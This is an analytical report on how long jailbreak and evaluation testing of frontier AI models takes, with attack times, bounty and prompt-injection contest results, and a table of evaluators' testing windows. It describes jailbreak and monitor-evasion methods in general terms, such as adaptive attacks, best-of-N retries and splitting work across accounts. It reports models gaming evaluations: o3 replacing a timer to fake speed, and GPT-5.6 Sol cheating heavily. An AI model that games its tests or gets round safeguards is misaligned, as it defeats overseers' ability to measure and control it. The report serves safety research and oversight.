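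Safeguards can be much weaker for some harms, and in some companies' models, than in others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies describes one model that his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among different companies' latest models, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to around 5 hours. Davies calls hours of attack "a pretty rough metric", but differences of this size are probably real. Developers put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, and a classifier trained to spot questions about pathogens does not stop fraud. The institute found that coverage could be uneven even within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

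The UK AI Security Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. However, the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model that complies with a dangerous request may still give answers that are inaccurate or that a novice can't use. Attack times measure how long safeguards last, which is only one part of how hard it would be to cause harm.

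More capable models are not much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute analyzed data from a public attack competition and found that models' scores on a hard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the money and effort that companies put into building, testing and deploying them. This partly supports longer testing, though the data can't separate the benefit of more testing from that of better classifiers. Attackers broke models with downloadable weights very quickly, since anyone with a copy can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off its monitors.

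### Results from 2026 models

OpenAI reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity query that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI confirmed that the final set-up blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside red-teamers, but that is weaker evidence about whether it blocks the one UK AISI found.

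GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of attack and repair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, often within hours. The model seemed to keep its full hacking ability while jailbroken. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI states that it dealt with all their findings before launch.

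If the repairs had removed most of the available jailbreaks, UK AISI should have taken longer to find each new one. OpenAI doesn't give the time for each round, but UK AISI succeeded in every round, which suggests that many jailbreaks remained. OpenAI itself considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and aims to make them hard to find.

These testers had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the monitoring model that decides whether to block an answer, read the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The private organisations could also see the monitor's reasoning and the labels. An outsider usually learns only that an attempt failed, and repeated failures may get the account closed. A similarly skilled outsider would therefore probably need more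 hours than the published figures, but nobody seems to have timed the same experts with and without this access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 illustrates how much the time needed to break a model's safeguards depends on what counts as success. UK AISI tested the final launch version of the model's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps as an agent, but they couldn't reliably get it through a complete long task. UK AISI described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window" and warned against comparing them with its times for other models, partly because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

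The same ambiguity led to a public argument after launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claims to have jailbroken the model shortly after its release, while Anthropic denies that it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a five-level severity scale. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. On the last factor, a technique that is already public gets the top score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. The number of hours to the first success therefore affects only part of the score.

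OpenAI reports that in later tests of GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations found no jailbreak that both broke its policies and preserved the model's abilities. OpenAI's own staff did find new jailbreaks, which they then worked to block. OpenAI's account of this testing doesn't include a time from UK AISI to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the red-teaming company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks on individual tasks. Anthropic's review concluded that one involved only permitted help. Four of the others ended in a working exploit, but a second, weaker model had to supply critical steps. Another company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

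Seventy-four hours without a universal jailbreak, against six hours to find one in GPT-5.5, is only weak evidence of which model is harder to break. Assuming a constant chance of success per hour, the rule of three puts the average time to a jailbreak above about 25 hours in the first case, at 95% confidence. This overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5, where a single success after six hours is compatible with an average of up to about 240. Trajectory Labs and UK AISI also have different staff, methods and access.

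### Prizes and crowds

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a larger group, a bounty Anthropic ran in 2024 on a prototype set of classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

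In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version of its Constitutional Classifiers to the public and challenged people to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. After five days someone got past all eight levels. Four people eventually did so, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

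Both groups did a similar amount of work, but one had two months and the other about a week. This fits the theory that the amount of testing matters more than calendar time. The difference in outcome is harder to interpret, because the public version refused less and had fewer questions. Luck could also explain some of the difference. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, a group that spends 3,000 hours will miss it 44% of the time.

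Anthropic's safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attacks from these crowds, while UK AISI usually needs hours or days to break a system's safeguards. An hour from an experienced professional with inside access is probably worth many hours from a hobbyist, but nobody can calculate the ratio from these results because the systems differed.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, that tested 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. These agents read web pages and files and can act on a user's behalf. Participants made 1.8 million attempts at prompt injection (planting instructions that make an agent break its rules), and more than 60,000 succeeded. In follow-up tests on 19 models, nearly all broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

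About 3% of the contest attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent, an attacker with that success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 20 attempts.

OpenAI reports that the share of prompt injections its models resisted in one internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. That is a gain of only a few percentage points, but by the same calculation it raises the number of attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success from about 18 to about 330. The calculation assumes independent attempts, and real attempts aren't independent, since a method that fails 50 times may never work and one that succeeds may work every time. OpenAI avoids this problem in a separate jailbreak test by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attack within a given budget.

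Companies can also recruit large numbers of people to attack a model before its release. For Fable 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a private contest on the new model and a public one on an older model, Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards. The public contest had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026, four days before Fable 5's launch. Testing an older model in public gives the developer some of the variety of public attacks without releasing the new model, although a jailbreak that works on one model may not work on the other.

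### Predicting rare failures from small tests

Even 100,000 attempts are few compared with the number a popular service receives. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that keeps trying variations of a forbidden request. With 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are poor guides to current safeguards. The more lasting result is that the success rate rose smoothly with the number of attempts, so the researchers could predict the effect of many attempts from a few.

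*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, Mu et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to a whole population of users. A model that answers a request harmlessly 999 times may answer it harmfully the next time. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate this from the probability the model gives to each successive piece of the text, so they can detect a one-in-a-million chance without asking a million times.

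The forecast concerns the riskiest request among n requests. Let p be its elicitation probability. The researchers rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It leads to an approximate rule:

−ln p = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the highest probabilities in the test. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks by a fixed factor, so p approaches 1.

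Suppose p is the probability that the riskiest request in a set gets a harmful answer, and that −ln p halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Each tenfold increase then replaces p with its square root. If the riskiest of 100 test requests gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, the forecast for the riskiest request is about 3% in a set of 1,000, 18% in a set of 10,000, and 42% in a set of 100,000. Anyone who sent each of the 100 test requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answers.

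This forecasting method gets more information from a short test than the rule of three does, because it uses near misses as well as failures. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. When the requests were for dangerous information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That margin is wide, but a developer can still use the forecasts to judge whether a failure is likely to appear in the first week of use or not for years.

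The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which developers have but outside testers often don't. It also assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, which may be roughly true for ordinary users. But attackers look for kinds of requests that the test left out, and they change their approach when something fails.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A high score against a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence and kept adjusting them, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

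Stronger commercial safeguards show the same pattern at lower rates. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers hundreds of thousands of attempts using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The models stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks, and most of the attacks that succeeded adapted over several tries.

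The institute changed how it judged whether answers were harmful. It first used a majority vote of three AI models. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which adds Fable 5.1, required at least four of five judges to agree. A stricter panel rejects more doubtful successes, so the same attacks can produce a lower success rate on an unchanged model.

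Developers' own scores need similar care. OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card has a similar comparison on a fixed set of jailbreaks, and OpenAI explains there that it expected the older models to do worse because it had created the prompts to defeat them. A new model will tend to score better than its predecessors on prompts that defeated them. To guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data, which makes the result more credible.

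In the Astra tests, none of the earlier cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI retested produced a qualifying exploit, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. However, searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. If OpenAI had spent its last week only retesting old attacks, it would have found no qualifying exploits and thought the model was safer than it was.

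### Hours before and after launch

Five testers working eight hours a day for eight days put in 320 hours. If a thousand hobbyists each spend an hour a day on the new model, they pass that total on the first day and reach 7,000 hours within a week. That guess is plausible, since only 339 people spent 3,700 hours on Anthropic's 2025 challenge.

How much this matters depends on how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find. The table shows each group's chance of finding a particular jailbreak, assuming every hour of work has the same chance of success.

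| Average time to find the jailbreak | Testers, 4 days (160 hours) | Testers, 8 days (320 hours) | Testers, 16 days (640 hours) | Hobbyists, first week (7,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 80% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 hours | 15% | 27% | 47% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 hours | 2% | 3% | 6% | 50% |

The first few days of testing are very valuable for finding easy jailbreaks. The second eight days help most with jailbreaks that take around 1,000 hours to find, but after all 16 days the testers still miss more than half of these, and the public almost certainly finds the missed ones within a week of release. Five testers would need about 75 working days for a 95% chance of finding a 1,000-hour jailbreak.

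Making each hour of testing more productive may be cheaper than adding hours. If inside access and experience make a tester's hour as productive as ten of a hobbyist's, the 320 hours count as 3,200. The testers' chance of finding the 1,000-hour jailbreak then rises from 27% to 96%, the same as if they had tested for 80 days without those advantages. A developer that gives testers eight days but hides its classifiers' decisions from them may be wasting much of that time.

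The outlook is worse if there are many jailbreaks. Suppose there are 20 separate jailbreaks, each of which takes 1,000 hours of work to find on average, whoever is looking. In eight days the testers find five or six. The hobbyists then find one of the rest after about 70 hours of combined work, or less than two hours into launch day. Doubling the testing window to 16 days delays that first public jailbreak by about 40 minutes.

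That calculation probably overstates the hobbyists' success, because one repair may remove several related jailbreaks. It also counts any jailbreak as a defeat, although a narrow one that takes great skill to use may do little damage. Still, it explains how a developer can fix everything its testers report and face a new jailbreak almost immediately.

### What the developer can see and change

A company can monitor attackers who use its own service. Trajectory Labs sent about 88 requests an hour in its work on Fable 5.1, and participants in Anthropic's 2025 challenge sent about 80. At that pace, a 1,000-hour search involves more than 80,000 requests. If the company's monitors flagged even one request in 1,000 and it closed the account each time, the attacker would need a new account roughly every 12 hours of work. Testers in organised red-teaming don't face this obstacle, because the organisers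 want them to continue.

OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds and can restrict, suspend or ban them. In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk material in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. With Astra, OpenAI added a stricter version of the model's behaviour for accounts it considers risky, so the model becomes harder to attack once an attacker attracts suspicion.

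A careful attacker can get around these controls by dividing the work among several accounts or using a trusted customer's stolen account. OpenAI includes both possibilities in its own threat model. An attacker may also develop a jailbreak slowly and use it only once, which leaves little for monitors to find.

OpenAI reports that in its automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6, the best universal jailbreak initially let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark despite the safeguards. After repairs, the model completed none. This result applies only to that attack, as UK AISI's continuing success shows. OpenAI also has a 24-hour on-call team to respond to new jailbreaks, and Anthropic runs a standing programme for researchers to report them. These measures help most when the person who finds a jailbreak wants it fixed, since a criminal has every reason to keep it private.

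Safeguards can be useful even if they eventually fail. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can easily use it. During that period, software companies can repair flaws and governments can prepare. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, the severity of a jailbreak depends on its date. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, because the example assumes that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, since every scanner detects the flaw. Delay helps less with information about making a pathogen, which can't be patched in the same way.

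### What another week of testing adds

None of these studies measured how the length of testing affected the model's safety. To do that, a developer could save copies of its safeguards after one week and after four weeks of red-teaming, then have new attackers test both. UK AISI's rounds with GPT-5.6 come closest, and it would be very informative to know how many hours attackers took to first succeed in each round. If that time rose from one round to the next, the repairs were working and another round was probably worthwhile. If it stayed at a few hours, the developer needed a different kind of safeguard more than another week of the same testing.

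Even without that experiment, some uses of extra time look well justified. UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 left open whether the final safeguards stopped it. A corrected configuration and a short retest could have answered that, probably within days. Testing longer tasks is another good use of the time. With Fable 5, the red-teamers needed about two days after their first success to learn how far it extended to agents, where the more serious cyber risks lie.

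The case is much weaker for keeping the same team on the same task until it stops finding jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 had more than a month of outside testing, and UK AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks. For harms that a company can detect and reverse, it would often do better to release the model to a limited group and keep red-teamers working alongside real users. Where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, two more weeks of testing can't make up for safeguards that experts keep breaking within hours. The developer should withhold the dangerous ability from general users until it has stronger safeguards.

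## How long outside testers have had

External evaluators usually have between a few days and three weeks with a new model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Some of the original documents give more detail, including OpenAI's o3 system card (2025), METR's report on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

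| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access before release | What the evaluator or developer reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Unstated | Recruiting began about 7 months before launch | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Testing went on until late June, after launch | miclchen |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 12 days for the smaller o1-mini | miclchen |
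| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR tested an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | Most of the work took "a single week" | miclchen |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days | METR: "only three weeks" | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | First access came four weeks before launch | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | A week or less | Anthropic: "fairly short notice" | miclchen |
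| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 10 days to first findings | METR: "two weeks", with a late warning about a bug | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | CAISI had a week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | CAISI had a week; Apollo gave no formal assessment | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model | OpenAI |
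| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | UK AISI | At least two days | "A compressed testing window" | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Four private red-teaming firms | Over a month | OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | METR | Unstated | No robust measurement, because the model cheated so often | METR |

Since late 2024, outside testers have most often had about a week to test a system before release. In UK AISI's three-tier scheme, that is roughly enough time for the automated tests, but it leaves little or none for hand-built attacks or studies with human volunteers.

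### METR and o3

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025. OpenAI says METR worked on the two models for 15 days, while METR says three weeks. Both may be right, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. METR tested earlier checkpoints of the models, and OpenAI shared some of its internal results to help METR interpret its findings.

METR gave the models software tasks and compared the results with how long the tasks take people. It estimated that o3 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about an hour and a half, which was better than METR had projected from earlier models. It also detected o3 cheating in about 1% of attempts. One task was to speed up a program that runs on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by replacing the timer so that the program seemed to take almost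 no time.

Two or three weeks was therefore long enough for a useful measurement and an important discovery. But METR warned that it had tested "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time...* reported that METR expected o3 could score higher "with more elicitation effort", meaning more work to get the model's best performance.

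Underestimating a model's capabilities matters most when the model is close to a threshold. METR didn't think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, so a somewhat higher score on software tasks might have changed little. In biology, OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold but also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. An extra week of testing would have mattered much more there.

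More time wouldn't have solved all of METR's problems. METR saw no sign of sandbagging (a model deliberately hiding what it can do) in o3's outputs, but outputs alone might not have been enough to detect it. According to OpenAI, reliable detection will probably require evaluators to analyse a model's internal reasoning.

Some readers took METR to mean that it had less time to test o3 than o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. A correction to the TechCrunch story, which also appears in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, makes clear that METR didn't mean this. METR had only six days with o1-preview, less than it had with o3.

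Testing time grew again with GPT-5. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. It could also use an automated monitor to review GPT-5's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls this evaluation "a big step forward". The monitor helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, which it could not establish for o3. The extra week may have helped, but access to the model's reasoning seems to have mattered more.

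### Two weeks that shrank

METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how one testing window unfolded. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second would be the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

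All the results in METR's report date from after the warning, except where it refers to the early checkpoint. METR therefore had about two days to collect new results for the preliminary version, and a week until it published the final one on 19 November.

METR could manage this because most of the work was automated. AI agents attempted the tasks, and a monitor based on GPT-5 checked 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them by hand. METR had more trouble testing whether the model would do better with other scaffolds, which required extra engineering. It tried two alternatives, which seemed to do worse, but it didn't complete a like-for-like comparison. Automation evidently makes it much easier to repeat a known test at short notice, though it helps less with a question the evaluator hasn't prepared for.

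### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, preparation was the main obstacle. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and a second on Monday 26 January, leaving at most eight working days before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo had less time to test than these dates suggest.

Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo, which expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time". UK AISI had three working days to test the same model.

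Short testing windows probably weaken tests for scheming more than tests of ability. An evaluator can give the same programming task to one model after another, but a test of honesty loses much of its value when the model recognises it. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 was given a reason to score below 50% but still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. That result is less reassuring because the model's output in 52% of those samples included a suspicion that its alignment was being tested, and in some it correctly named the kind of test. An evaluator can repeat such a test within three days, but is unlikely to have time to design one that the model won't recognise.

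Because of Apollo's decision, nobody outside Anthropic could cite an Apollo assessment as evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe or unsafe. The decision itself doesn't mean the model was unsafe, and having no assessment is arguably better than a hurried all-clear that readers might have mistaken for a thorough one.

### What testers have told reporters

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that eight people, all either OpenAI staff or outside testers, described having "just days" for evaluations that would normally take "several months". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with six months of testing for GPT-4. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI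 cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* objected that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. None of the testing periods disclosed since GPT-4o has lasted that long. However, this is one person's anonymous recollection, and testers in 2022 had little idea what to look for in such a model. With today's experience and tools, they might find the same abilities in a week.

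Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing, and its work on GPT-5.6 lends this some support. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That equals about 800 A100s running nonstop for the 36 days between the private testers' first access and the launch. UK AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round, so the automatic search hadn't replaced them.

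More time for testers would not resolve two other complaints in the Financial Times report. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released version. OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical. OpenAI had also committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as fine-tuning a model (training it further) on biological data to see how dangerous it could become, but according to the report it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly.

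The dated records only partly support the report. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before launch, which fits the six-month figure. METR had 15 days with o3, far less than several months but more than the "less than a week" that some testers reportedly got. Testers of the same model probably had quite different amounts of time.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers complained that some of them had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often share one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers, so they soon reach the cap and can't finish large evaluations before launch.

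METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max illustrates how much such a cap could slow testing. METR allowed each attempt up to 32 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so its 385 runs could have used about 12 billion in total. At a hypothetical cap of 1 million tokens a minute, that would take more than eight days, or over a month if the evaluator shared the cap equally with three others. The model gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, and with that allowance the runs would take 32 hours, or more than five days under the shared cap. A smaller allowance may not be safe for harder tasks, because UK AISI found that GPT-5.5's performance on cyberattack tasks was still improving at limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

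Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side". Testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to keep complaints to themselves, so public complaints may understate the problem. But reporters tend to hear from people who are unhappy, and neither article gives a count of testers who thought they had enough time.

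Better tests may also be too expensive to build in time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, however many days it had with the model. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy them.

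Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that release is no longer the important threshold, because a capable and misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Evaluators who worked with the developer during training could also warn about those dangers.

### What a day of access is worth

Two evaluators given the same number of days may be able to do very different work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

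Outside testers' access to a model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may be able to fine-tune the model. With white-box access, they can examine and alter everything inside the model. Deeper access can save time, since evaluators who see the probabilities can forecast rare failures from far fewer tests.

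SecureBio's experience suggests that the version of a model testers receive matters, as well as how long they have it. OpenAI gave SecureBio eight days with GPT-5.5 and switched off the filters that block biological content, but the model itself refused so many requests in one set of laboratory-style tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version, which set a record on a test of whether a model can evade the screening of DNA orders. Twice as long with the ordinary version might only have produced more refusals.

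Testers can also work faster if they know more about the system at the start. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could share the results of internal tests, details of their safeguards and the make-up of the training data, so that evaluators know where to look. The four firms that red-teamed GPT-5.6 had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, so they didn't need to spend their first days learning how its safeguards worked.

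Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they rarely have time to design new tests, build their own scaffolds or repeat a test that went wrong. More time also reduces false alarms, since evaluators can check a worrying result before they report it. This is a judgement based on published reports, earlier research and conversations with experts. Nobody seems to have compared the findings of two similar teams that tested the same model, one for a week and the other for a month. METR's discovery of o3's cheating shows that evaluators can find more than obvious weaknesses in a short time, though METR's doubts about o3's full ability fit the general claim well.

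Evaluators with deep access could leak weaknesses in the safeguards or work out trade secrets from the model's probabilities, and someone on the developer's staff has to supervise them. A long testing window may delay the launch, or evaluators may end up testing a version that differs too much from the one on sale. Charnock and colleagues believe that companies can manage most of these problems with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person. They would match the depth of access to the model, from basic access for a minor update to full access for a large jump in ability.

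Even testers with deep access may not get a reliable measurement. METR had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company. METR tried to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time. Counting attempts at cheating as failures gave about 11 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Another week of the same tests would hardly have narrowed the range, because METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and those presumably take much longer than a week to build.

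### Gaps in the record

miclchen includes only models for which someone disclosed a duration, and warns that these may not represent the industry. Google DeepMind appears once, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, with access for "a number of weeks". Meta and xAI don't appear at all. It is hard to say which way this skews the picture. Companies have an obvious reason to publicise long windows, but Anthropic disclosed several very short ones.

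The reported periods are also hard to compare because some are in calendar days and others in working days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 ran from one Thursday to the next over Easter, so they included six weekdays at most. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 also included six weekdays, so its three working days with Opus 4.6 were about half as long. An evaluator who gets access a week before launch has less than a week to test, because the findings are due before launch. Charnock and colleagues describe the window for Sonnet 4.5 as "less than a week" in one place and as one week in another.

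Two eight-day testing windows can also differ greatly in how much they could influence a launch, depending on when they close. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its release, which gave OpenAI time to act on the findings. UK AISI finished testing Opus 4.5 about four days before its release.

Some reports came out too late to inform the public at launch. In METR's list of evaluations, the report on GPT-4o came nearly three months after the model's release, and the report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than a month after. The reports on o3 and GPT-5 are dated the same day as the models' releases. METR may have given the developers the main findings of the late reports sooner, but customers couldn't read them at launch.

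Confidentiality agreements also limit the public record. METR says OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about GPT-5.6's risks that depended on non-public information. OpenAI didn't use its review to change METR's conclusions or tone. METR considers a check for trade secrets reasonable, but advises the public not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. A dated log like the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would settle most doubts about how long evaluators had, without revealing trade secrets.

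### Whether the windows are shrinking

Large red-teaming campaigns have become much shorter since 2023. OpenAI began recruiting experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4. Red-teamers had about two and a half months with GPT-4o before its launch. The four private firms had 36 days with GPT-5.6. That is still the longest window disclosed in the past two years, and the only one clearly longer than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate.

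The time given to individual evaluators shows no steady decline. METR had 6 days with OpenAI's o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5, 15 with o3, 22 with GPT-5 and 10 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had at most five working days with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, then six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. UK AISI's figures could be the start of a decline, but three launches are too few to tell. The testers who spoke to Axios may be describing a real change in 2026 that the published figures don't yet show.

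Testers probably have more work to fit into each window now. METR put o3's limit at tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and even its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. Longer tasks cost more to write, run and grade. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours, and it ran only two of them, with five attempts at each across two checkpoints. Three weeks of testing a model that can do a day's work by itself will therefore cover a smaller share of its abilities than three weeks of testing o3 did.

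## Model updates that arrive faster than the tests

Outside testers rarely get more than three weeks with a model, and their findings apply to the version they tested. Developers keep changing the model and the instructions, tools and filters around it before and after launch, so customers may soon be using a different version.

### How a test result goes out of date

OpenAI updated two of its GPT-5.6 models for ChatGPT in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, reports cybersecurity results for "near-final, representative checkpoints" instead of the released models. OpenAI justifies this by saying it added no training designed to improve hacking skills between those checkpoints and the launch. Testing these checkpoints is sensible for a small change, though training meant for one purpose can affect other behaviour. The safeguards tested can also differ from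 those released, and a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final set-up.

Developers also use one product's test results to judge the safety of another. OpenAI treated most of GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computing power per answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it thought the extra computing power could affect the risk.

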